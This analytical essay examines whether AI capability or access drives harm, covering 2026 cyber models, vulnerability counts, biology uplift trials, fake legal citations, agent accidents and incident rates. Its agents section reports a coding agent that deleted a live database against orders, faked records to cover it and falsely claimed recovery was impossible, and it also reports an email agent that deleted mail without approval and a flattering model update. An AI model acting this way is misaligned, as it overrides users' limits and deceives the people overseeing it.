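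Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

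| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | Capability, with very narrow access |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards | Access, limited by refusals |
| July | AISI finds open-weight models four to seven months behind hosted ones in cyber tests | Access |
| 3 September | OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra but delays public access | Capability |
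| 1 December | AISI reports that two OpenAI models broke its hardest test network | Measurement of capability |

The June release does not give a clear date for a timing test. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to a weaker model, according to mythos.one, so the public did not get the full hacking ability. The US government also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. By October, Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to approved security teams.

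AISI's tests confirm that capability rose quickly. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI uses for testing. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

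| Model | Runs that broke the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is a clear jump in capability. The fall in cost from $429 to $168 is closer to a change in access, because the older model could already complete the task. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public could not simply buy this performance. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network during the attack.

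### Which counts bend, and when

Attacks should rise soon after April if capability alone drives cyber harm, but later if access matters more, once cheap open models or loosely guarded hosted ones are good enough. Several organisations publish relevant counts, though few cover the whole period consistently.

| Measure | Before Mythos Preview | Afterwards | Bend in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published per month | 5,045 in January | 10,740 in August | Yes, by June |
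| Exploited flaws, Google's count | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August | Faster than 2025, but the month is unclear |
| Additions to the US catalogue of exploited flaws | Up 43% in the first quarter | Up 37% on a year earlier in October | None visible |
| Median time from publication to that catalogue | 8.5 days in 2024, 5.0 in 2025 | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| Ransomware victims named by criminals | 8,835 in 2025, up 46% | No comparable figure | Unknown |
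| AI-assisted attacks reported to Britain's cyber agency | No count | "A marked rise" since September | September, but without numbers |

The number of published flaws shows the clearest change in trend. Epoch AI reports that in June, software companies and researchers disclosed more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in any month before Mythos Preview's announcement. Microsoft had averaged about 100 a month before June. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that the company's monthly releases listed 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

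This is good evidence that a capability jump can have large effects with few users. A two-month delay is also about what one would expect, since companies normally prepare a fix before they publish a flaw. Mythos Preview wasn't the only cause, because OpenAI had begun a similar defensive effort and other AI models were improving too. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, more organisations may also now assign official numbers to flaws, which would raise the published count without any change in software.

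However, attackers do not exploit every published flaw. When Microsoft published its September and October releases, attackers had exploited only three of the flaws in the first and one in the second. In July, the security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). They may still exploit some of the rest, because they can use a flaw for as long as anyone leaves it unrepaired.

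Exploited flaws did increase in 2026. Google's count, which Greig (2026) reports, averages about 17.6 a month from January to August, up two-thirds from 10.6 a month in 2025. But the increase began before Mythos Preview. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 71 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2024 and 146 in 2025, a rise of 105%. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had also grown by 43% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026). Beazley doesn't give the basis of its comparison in that summary, so the later figure of 37% isn't proof that growth slowed, though it gives no sign that growth sped up either.

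The totals also depend heavily on the source. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, lists 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026, nearly five times Google's number. It dates each flaw by its first listing rather than by the first attack, so a catalogue working through a backlog can change the trend even if the rate of attacks hasn't changed.

Google's researchers do see an effect of AI, but they attribute the 2026 increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that companies have already disclosed and patched, not to a flood of attacks on unknown flaws. This makes the series harder to use as a test. A restricted model that helps companies fix flaws can lead to more attacks even if no criminal ever uses it, because attackers can learn from each published fix that older copies of the software are vulnerable. They then need only a cheaper model, or their own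 skill, to attack customers who have not updated.

The time from disclosure to attack fits the same account but doesn't show when the change began. The median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the US catalogue fell by 3.5 days in 2025, before Mythos Preview was public. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). These are different measures, so comparing them can't show whether the interval shortened faster after April.

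Ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, would be a better measure of harm. BriefGlance's *Rapid7 Report* reports 8,835 posts in 2025 on the sites where gangs name their victims, up 46.4%. Victims who pay quickly may never be named, and gangs can exaggerate. Without comparable figures for 2026, the ransomware data neither support nor contradict the capability explanation.

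### JadePuffer and the autumn attacks

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attacker it named JadePuffer. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Sysdig as calling the case the first documented ransomware operation that a language model had driven "end-to-end". The AI agent broke into a server, moved on to the intended target, damaged a production database and handled the extortion. When one step failed, it rewrote its code in 31 seconds and carried on.

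The attack was less independent than "end-to-end" suggests. Ainauten's *The ‘first’ AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human* reports that a person chose the victim, set up the servers and supplied stolen credentials. According to Axios, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel also noticed that the model might have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the victim could not have recovered the data even after paying. A gang with both problems would not earn much. The attack used a flaw that researchers had catalogued in 2025, so it did not require anything like Mythos Preview's ability to discover new ones.

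Axios describes two other cases from the same weeks. In one, a lone hacker used AI to carry out in 72 hours an attack that would normally take weeks. In the other, criminals used AI-written malware to defraud financial organisations in Mexico. These cases show what some attackers can do, but security companies choose which cases to publish and have services to sell, so three reports in a fortnight do not establish how common such attacks are. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, concluded that AI mostly added to attackers' existing methods in the first half of the year.

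The best evidence of a broader rise comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In late September there had been no rise in attacks comparable with the record number of repairs, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Coverage of the agency's annual report on 3 November still described no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency said it had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

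These statements need not conflict. The annual report covers the year to 31 August, and victims often take weeks to discover and report an intrusion. An attack can also involve AI without exploiting a newly discovered flaw. But the NCSC has published no monthly numbers, and staff who have started looking for signs of AI will find more of them.

The agency's explanation points more to wider access than to new capabilities. Attackers were using software frameworks that developers had built to direct AI agents in testing companies' defences. They combined these with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to hosted models. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks did make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough.

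OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra that same September and rated it "Critical" for cyber risk, its highest category. The timing is weak evidence that new capabilities caused the attacks, because OpenAI delayed public access to the model, according to Mathrubhumi (2026), and the NCSC's account of the attacks doesn't involve it. The release of strong open-weight models in July and August fits the agency's explanation better.

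Nobody has yet seen what happens when an open model reaches Mythos Preview's level. If the lag of four to seven months had held for that model, an open equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its measurement could not predict that timing, because the jump in April was unusually large. The strongest evidence that capability drives cyber harm may therefore come only when attackers gain an ability that mainly defenders and vetted users have had so far.

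### From a test score to a victim

We can use a model's score to estimate what an attacker could do, but not how many attackers will try or what they will gain. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating its frequency and estimating its consequences. A capability test identifies the hazard and provides a little evidence about its frequency. Frequency also depends on whether AI saves criminals money, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little expertise and gets past defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are and what they want.

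Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate the point with phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, despite ChatGPT's launch. Another series, from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell sharply, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a company that gave away web domains. If that is right, phishing was limited more by the supply of free domains than by the supply of well-written emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures, and their evidence predates the AI agents of 2026.

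A successful hacker faces similar limits. Breaking into a network for $168 is cheap compared with most ransoms, but a criminal still has to find a victim who can pay, then negotiate and collect the money without getting caught. Spies have other motives and more patience. A model that finds unknown software flaws could be very valuable to them even if nobody else gets it, and the harm might stay secret for years.

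Test results can also understate the danger. AISI hardened its December network, while many real organisations leave known flaws unfixed or passwords exposed. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI's network had no defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's, but not necessarily easier than a poorly run one's.

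### Defenders with the same models

Defenders got Mythos Preview before most attackers had anything comparable, and they used the lead time to find and fix flaws. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 that the model had found in Firefox, according to Recorded Future. A British government pilot with advanced AI found hundreds of possible weaknesses in government networks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

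Finding a software flaw protects no one until the maker confirms and fixes it and customers install the fix. Anthropic said in June that these steps had become the bottleneck. They depend on staff, budgets and permission to take a hospital's or factory's computers offline, none of which improves as fast as AI models do. If fixes lag far enough behind discovery, a programme that gives defenders a head start will also leave attackers a longer list of published flaws.

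Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences. In its annual report, the agency expects the lasting advantage to stay with defenders, who control their own networks and can change them. Both views can be right because they concern different periods. In the formula for harmful successes, the chance that an attack succeeds may rise while organisations are catching up and fall once they have repaired their old software.

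### Biology without a wave to count

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, though not accurately, while biological attacks are too rare for yearly totals to be of much use. As of early 2026, there was no publicly known biological attack in which an AI system had given important help. This is consistent with current models adding little risk, but also with their adding a serious risk that has not yet led to an attack.

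Developers have strengthened safeguards in response to test results rather than waiting for casualties. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including classifiers that check requests and answers for help with biological weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI took similar steps in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. Both companies described these measures as precautions. They had not shown that their models could give a beginner decisive help, but they could no longer rule it out.

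An early trial found little effect. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Average accuracy with GPT-4 was higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

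Later models helped people more in written tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial where people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants scored an average of 63% with Opus 4, compared with 25% with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could work through on a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. Nine in ten reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

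Making a weapon takes more than a written plan, and the most informative trial took place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do practical work with or without language models during the summer of 2025. The tasks were a stand-in for the skills needed to build a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

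Those percentages represent about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, although chance could explain even that gap. The researchers estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a factor of 1.4 applied separately to each of three steps, someone would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. No such gain appeared in completed sequences, but with only nine completions, the trial could easily have failed to detect it.

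The trials suggest that models improve novices' answers much more than their laboratory work. They also show why a biology benchmark, like a hacking test, doesn't directly measure harm. The participants had legal materials, a prepared laboratory and no reason to fear arrest, advantages a real attacker would lack. But a determined attacker might practise for longer than one summer, and the models of late 2026 are considerably better than those in the trial.

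### Why the first event may come too late

A wave of cases is useful evidence when the early ones are small and later ones can be prevented. A hotline that finds a thousand fake images can still help stop the next hundred thousand. But it makes no sense to wait for several events before acting if a single one could kill millions.

Let *N* be the number of people who seriously attempt a catastrophic attack with a given tool, and *q* the chance that any one of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

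*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose *q* is 0.001, or one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, like those for the two rows below:

| Chance of success per person | 100 people try | 10,000 people try |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.001 | 9.5% | More than 99.99% |
| *q* = 0.0001 | 1.0% | 63% |

If 100 people try, disaster is unlikely, but the risk is far from negligible. If 10,000 try, disaster is almost certain, even though each person's chance of success is the same. Access therefore matters for rare harms too. When the probability of disaster, *P*, is small, it is roughly the number of people who try, *N*, times each person's chance of success, *q*, so doubling *N* raises the risk about as much as doubling *q*.

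By the same calculation, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If *q* is 0.001 and 100 people have tried, there is a 90.5% chance that none of them has succeeded. About 3,000 people would have to try before the chance of at least one success reached 95%. A government that relied on the record would probably see nothing for a long time and learn of the danger only when a catastrophe happened.

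The weak point is *N*, the number of people who would attempt mass murder, not the hundreds of millions who use a chatbot. Nobody knows how large *N* is, and ten thousand may be far too high. The attempts may also not be independent, because one leaked method for defeating a safeguard could raise everyone's chance of success at once. Widening access to a model would add to *N* only the few people who both intended mass murder and had a use for the model's help.

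### Hands, materials and the sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that attackers have always been held back less by a lack of information than by a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill, which AI cannot supply through a chat window. Past anthrax attacks offer some support for this view. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody is known to have died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The FBI attributed them to a US Army anthrax researcher, who already had the skill and materials that outsiders lack.

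The argument becomes clearer if *q* is a product:

*q* = *k* × *m* × *l*

Here *k* is the chance of having a workable plan, *m* the chance of getting the materials and *l* the chance of doing the laboratory work successfully. Even if AI raises *k* to its maximum of one, *q* can't exceed *m* × *l*. If only one person in ten thousand could manage both the materials and the laboratory work, the risk would stay in the table's lower row. Materials and skill would then be the main limit, and controls on laboratories and on the sale of dangerous DNA might do more good than restrictions on models.

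The laboratory trial supports the sceptics' view of beginners using models from mid-2025. It is less reassuring about trained biologists, whose *l* is already much higher and who may lack only one specialised piece of knowledge. AI can also raise *l* by helping someone find out why an experiment failed, and the modest gains in individual tasks may reflect this. Even if *q* were ten times smaller, the risk would still be 63% if 10,000 people tried, so the sceptics' case depends on the number of serious attackers remaining small as well as on laboratory work remaining hard.

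Researchers could narrow this disagreement with larger trials, without waiting for an attack. To reliably detect whether AI doubles the completion rate from 6% to 12%, they would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the 2025 trial. They would also have to repeat the trials as models improve, because a reassuring result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

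## Accidents and the amount of use

Few chatbot users would ever attempt a biological attack, but any of them can have an accident. A lawyer may file a brief full of invented court cases, or a programmer's AI agent may wipe a database, without either person intending harm. Unlike the risk of misuse, the risk of accidents therefore depends on how many people use AI in total and how often they use it.

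A simple relation separates the factors:

accidents = *U* × *e* × *c*

total damage = accidents × *D*

*U* is the number of uses, *e* the number of errors per use, *c* the chance that nobody catches an error before it does harm, and *D* the average damage when that happens. Wider access mainly raises *U*, while a better model should lower *e*. The numbers below are invented:

| Situation | Uses | Errors per 1,000 uses | Uncaught | Accidents | Damage each | Total damage |
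|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 million | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Use grows tenfold, errors halve | 10 million | 5 | 10% | 5,000 | $100 | $500,000 |
| People also check less and hand over larger tasks | 10 million | 5 | 20% | 10,000 | $500 | $5 million |

In the second row, each use is half as risky as before, but there are five times as many accidents because use has grown tenfold. For the number of accidents to stay the same, *e* × *c* would have to fall to a tenth of its earlier value.

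In the third row, people check the better model's work less, catch fewer of its errors, and give it tasks in which a mistake does five times as much damage. The number of accidents per use returns to its original level, but the total damage is 50 times the original figure. This can happen without recklessness, because checking work that is nearly always right is tedious, and people will give a day's work to a model that can do it. Better capability can therefore reduce errors and still increase the damage, partly because a better tool also attracts more users.

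### False citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim, because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the decisions, they submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling, and the research services Westlaw and Lexis briefly added its text to their databases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

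Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it held 2,203 cases by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In November, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Most of the others involve people who represent themselves.

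In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether the models had improved in the meantime. They gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The table sets three of their results beside the American cases in Charlotin's database, which Langham (2026) lists by year in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*.

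| Year | US cases | False citations by a default ChatGPT model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | About 25% (GPT-3.5) |
| 2024 | 37 | 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) |
| 2025 | 524 | 6.57% (GPT-5.1, late 2025) |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | No figure |

Cases rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024, both small numbers, while the models became far more accurate. The later rise is harder to interpret because accuracy had slipped by GPT-5.1. But that model was released in November 2025, too late to explain most of that year's cases, and it still made only about a quarter as many false citations as GPT-3.5. So worse models are not the main reason cases rose nearly 50-fold in two years.

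The gain in accuracy per citation also overstates the improvement in whole documents, because newer models cite more cases. Suppose each citation is false independently of the others. A brief with four citations from a model that is wrong 25% of the time has a 68% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.75⁴). With fifteen citations and an error rate of 6.57%, the chance is 64%. These citation counts are invented, but a much more accurate model can produce almost as many briefs with fake citations if it cites more cases in each.

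*AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (LawSites, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 people, conducted in September and October 2025 by 8am, a company that sells software to law firms. In the survey, 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. A doubling of users alone cannot explain a 14-fold rise in cases between 2024 and 2025. Existing users may have relied on AI for many more documents, and judges may have become quicker to notice fakes.

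People without lawyers account for about three-fifths of the American cases in 2025 and 2026. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 federal civil cases a quarter before AI tools became widespread and 6,423 afterwards, while cases filed by lawyers fell by 3%. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that self-representation rose little in fields such as labour law, where people can get a lawyer cheaply or the market supplies one, and fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in social security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. This fits the idea that people turn to chatbots when they cannot afford a lawyer, although counts of filings cannot show who used a chatbot. If that is right, wider access helps people bring claims but also creates more chances to file fake citations.

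Errors may also have become harder to catch. The cases GPT-3.5 named were mostly famous, with a median of more than 500 citations by other courts. For GPT-4o the median was as low as 105, and Liu and colleagues point out that obscure cases are harder to verify, especially for people who cannot pay for a legal database. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counts, someone had cited a real case for a point it does not support. Catching that mistake requires reading the case, because checking that it exists is not enough.

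Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small ones. Lawyers at such firms have fewer colleagues to check a brief, but these firms are also the most common kind, so the figure does not prove that they are more careless.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a matter when a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. It therefore measures accidents only indirectly, since each entry means that the person filing missed the error and the judge or the other side caught it. More careful checking by courts raises the count even as it reduces the damage. In early June 2026, Charlotin's count was about 1,058, while Lexis had marked 889 American decisions and Westlaw 797. UNC Law Library notes that all three miss cases where nobody caught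 the error or the court never wrote about it.

The count may have stopped accelerating in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Charlotin had 712 decisions on 29 December 2025 and was adding five or six a day, up from two or three in September. He had 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,203 in October, or about five more a day in both periods. Courts may be seeing a steady number of new cases. But Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much", so the rate may instead reflect how much time he has to add cases. He has also kept finding older ones, since the October total includes 939 from before 2026, more than the 712 he had in late December.

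### Agents with permission to act

Unlike a false citation, which has no effect until someone files it, an AI agent can do damage before anyone has read its output, because it carries out tasks by operating other software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent deleted his live database and faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Lemkin recovered the data, despite a message from the agent that recovery was impossible.

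That same month a user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, lost a set of files. A command to create a new folder had failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed, so each file it tried to move there overwrote the one before. A programmer typing the same commands might have noticed the first failure, but the agent ran them all without checking.

Lemkin's order to stop was only a text instruction, and the agent still had technical permission to delete the database. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. This limits the damage from each error but does not reduce the number of errors.

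People are more tempted to grant such permissions to better models. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without human help doubles about every four months, and that agents' consistency and predictability improve more slowly than their ability. An agent that can work for an hour gives its user fewer chances to step in than one that stops every five minutes, and it can build an hour's work on an early mistake.

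In early 2026 a program called OpenClaw brought similar risks to people's private lives. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had released it for free a few months earlier, and it became very popular in late January. It runs on the user's own computer, receives instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and uses an existing model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's, to work out what to do. Users can let it read their email, change files and run commands.

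In February, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, described how OpenClaw began deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, so she tried it on her real one, which was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait. Messages from her phone did not stop it, and she had to run to the computer. Yue's account is a single anecdote, but it closely matches the third row of the invented table. An expert saw good results on a small task and handed over a bigger one, where a new error did more damage.

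OpenClaw comes close to an access jump, because Steinberger trained no new model, and programmers could already let a model run commands on their machines. OpenClaw let more people use an agent and let the agent reach more of each person's accounts and files. Its popularity probably depended partly on model quality, since the models of late 2025 were better at long tasks than those of a year before, and few people would have used an assistant that usually failed. Nobody has a reliable count of the tasks people gave OpenClaw or of the losses that followed, so we cannot tell whether an hour of its use was more dangerous than an hour with an earlier agent.

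### Users in crisis

When a chatbot's user is in mental distress, often the only person who can catch a bad answer is the one it may hurt, so errors almost always go uncaught. With enough users, even a very low error rate then matters. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million. Most of them would presumably have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have found the conversation helpful. But if it answered badly in 1% of these cases, an invented figure, 12,000 people a week would get a bad answer at a dangerous moment.

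Most known cases of serious harm come from lawsuits. By spring 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight wrongful-death suits, and Google faced one over its chatbot Gemini. Courts have yet to decide the allegations in these suits. The number of suits also depends on whether families find the conversations and a lawyer willing to take the case, so it is a poor measure of how many deaths a chatbot contributed to.

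OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users excessively. The update had changed the model's manner without a jump in capability or access. Flattery and encouragement of self-harm require no new ability, and hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

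A change in model behaviour is therefore a third possible cause of harm. It can raise errors per use for every user overnight. Flattery probably also makes errors harder to catch, because people have little reason to question an answer that agrees with them. In April 2025 people got worse answers to ordinary questions, whereas weaker refusals widen access by letting people get something harmful that they asked for.

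The episode isolates the effect of the model's behaviour unusually well, since the number of users can hardly have changed much in a few days. The evidence of harm is weaker, because users posted alarming replies but nobody counted the people who acted on them. In the best-known lawsuit, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, blame the design of GPT-4o for his death, but the update cannot explain it because he died on 11 April 2025, two weeks earlier. If the parents are right, the model's behaviour was already dangerous for some users, and the update made an existing problem much more visible.

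The harm a model causes depends on both how it behaves and how many people use it, and each amplifies the effect of the other. The same flattery in a model with a thousand users would have interested mainly researchers. ChatGPT's users would also have been much safer with a model that reliably challenged delusions.

### A falling rate and a rising total

Car safety researchers divide deaths by distance driven. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and AI researchers, looked for a similar measure for advanced AI and found that use is growing substantially faster than incidents. They built one index of incidents and one of use, each an average of several data series. Before averaging, they divided each series by its 2023 value, where one existed, so that both indices start at 1.

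| Index | What goes into it | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Entries in the AI Incident Database; lawsuits; OpenAI's moderation figures; Anthropic's account bans and child-abuse reports | 3.77 |
| Use | Gemini and ChatGPT users; ChatGPT messages; tokens processed; business spending on AI models, counted twice | 19.26 |

Recorded incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew by about 350% a year. Recorded incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, to 0.196 times their initial level.

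The ratio falls whichever single series is left out, reaching between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level in 2025. Trout and colleagues tried 45 combinations with one or two series missing, and the ratio fell in 44. The exception left out both the public incident database and the lawsuits, so it relied on company figures with hardly any data for 2023.

The study lists substantial caveats. Three annual data points cannot establish a statistical trend, and several series have no value for 2023. The incident index combines actual harm, misuse that companies blocked, and claims not proved in court, so it does not measure accidents alone. Companies that look harder also find more violations. The use index is affected by newer models, which process many more tokens for the same question. Most of its series also describe consumers, though the study is mainly about businesses, which often do not disclose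 their failures.

Underreporting could also explain part of the fall. As AI becomes routine, newspapers may ignore failures they would have covered in 2023, and Trout and colleagues suspect that this effect outweighs the extra attention AI now gets. If the share of incidents that enter the record had halved, the true ratio would be about 39% of its 2023 level instead of 20%. Underreporting would explain the whole fall only if that share had dropped to about a fifth of what it was. That would be a large drop, but nobody has measured the share.

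The study's best-matched comparison, which uses only OpenAI's figures for 2024 to 2025, shows a much smaller improvement. Messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold in that time and the company's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by 12.5%. The main index, by comparison, fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection at OpenAI may hide some real progress, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the 80% figure.

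The study supports the view that the recorded rate of trouble per use is falling, but not that total harm is falling, since the incident index nearly quadrupled. If real incidents grew as fast as the index, total harm would stay level only if the average incident did about a quarter as much damage as before.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst cases are becoming more costly. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false claims in its AI search results, saying they had lost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions. A few extreme cases do not show that the average incident has become worse, but insurers have to hold enough money to pay for them. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers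 set premiums by how much a customer uses AI as well as by its revenue or number of employees.

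## Where safety gates can sit and what each has achieved

A safety gate is a point where someone can test, restrict, delay or refuse a model, a feature or a user. An AI capability passes through several gates between the training run and the victim, and different people control them.

| Gate, in the order a capability meets it | Who holds it | Can the holder reverse a decision that was too lax? |
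|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Developer | Yes, until release |
| Filter on training data | Developer | Only by training again |
| Publication of weights | Developer | No |
| Identity checks, payment or vetting | Company that hosts the model | Yes, within hours |
| Launch of a feature | Owner of the product | Yes, within hours |
| Listing and payment | Model repositories, app stores, payment firms | Partly, because copies survive |
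| Law | Legislators, regulators, courts | Yes, but slowly |

### Capability thresholds and lead time

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or hold back release. OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra, for example, after rating it "Critical" for cyber risk. A threshold that delays release can prevent every kind of public misuse during the delay, because outsiders do not yet have the model, but lawful users also have to wait.

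Pilz and colleagues make the main argument for gating at this point. Companies that spend the most on computing power usually reach a dangerous capability first, and a government can watch a few large companies more easily than thousands of small ones. Holding back the model delays the spread of the capability but does not prevent it. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make developers test for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn, so that others can prepare during the delay.

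How much lead time is worth depends on how fast defenders move. Suppose organisations repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. After a lead time of *L* months, the share still exposed is

exposed share = 0.5^(*L*/*h*)

The repair rates below are invented, but the lead times are the two ends of AISI's estimate for open-weight models in cyber tests.

| Time to repair half of what remains | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
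|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

Three more months of delay halve the exposure if defenders are quick but make little difference if defenders are slow. The flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found during their head start are the best evidence that a delay can help, although nobody knows how many attacks the head start prevented.

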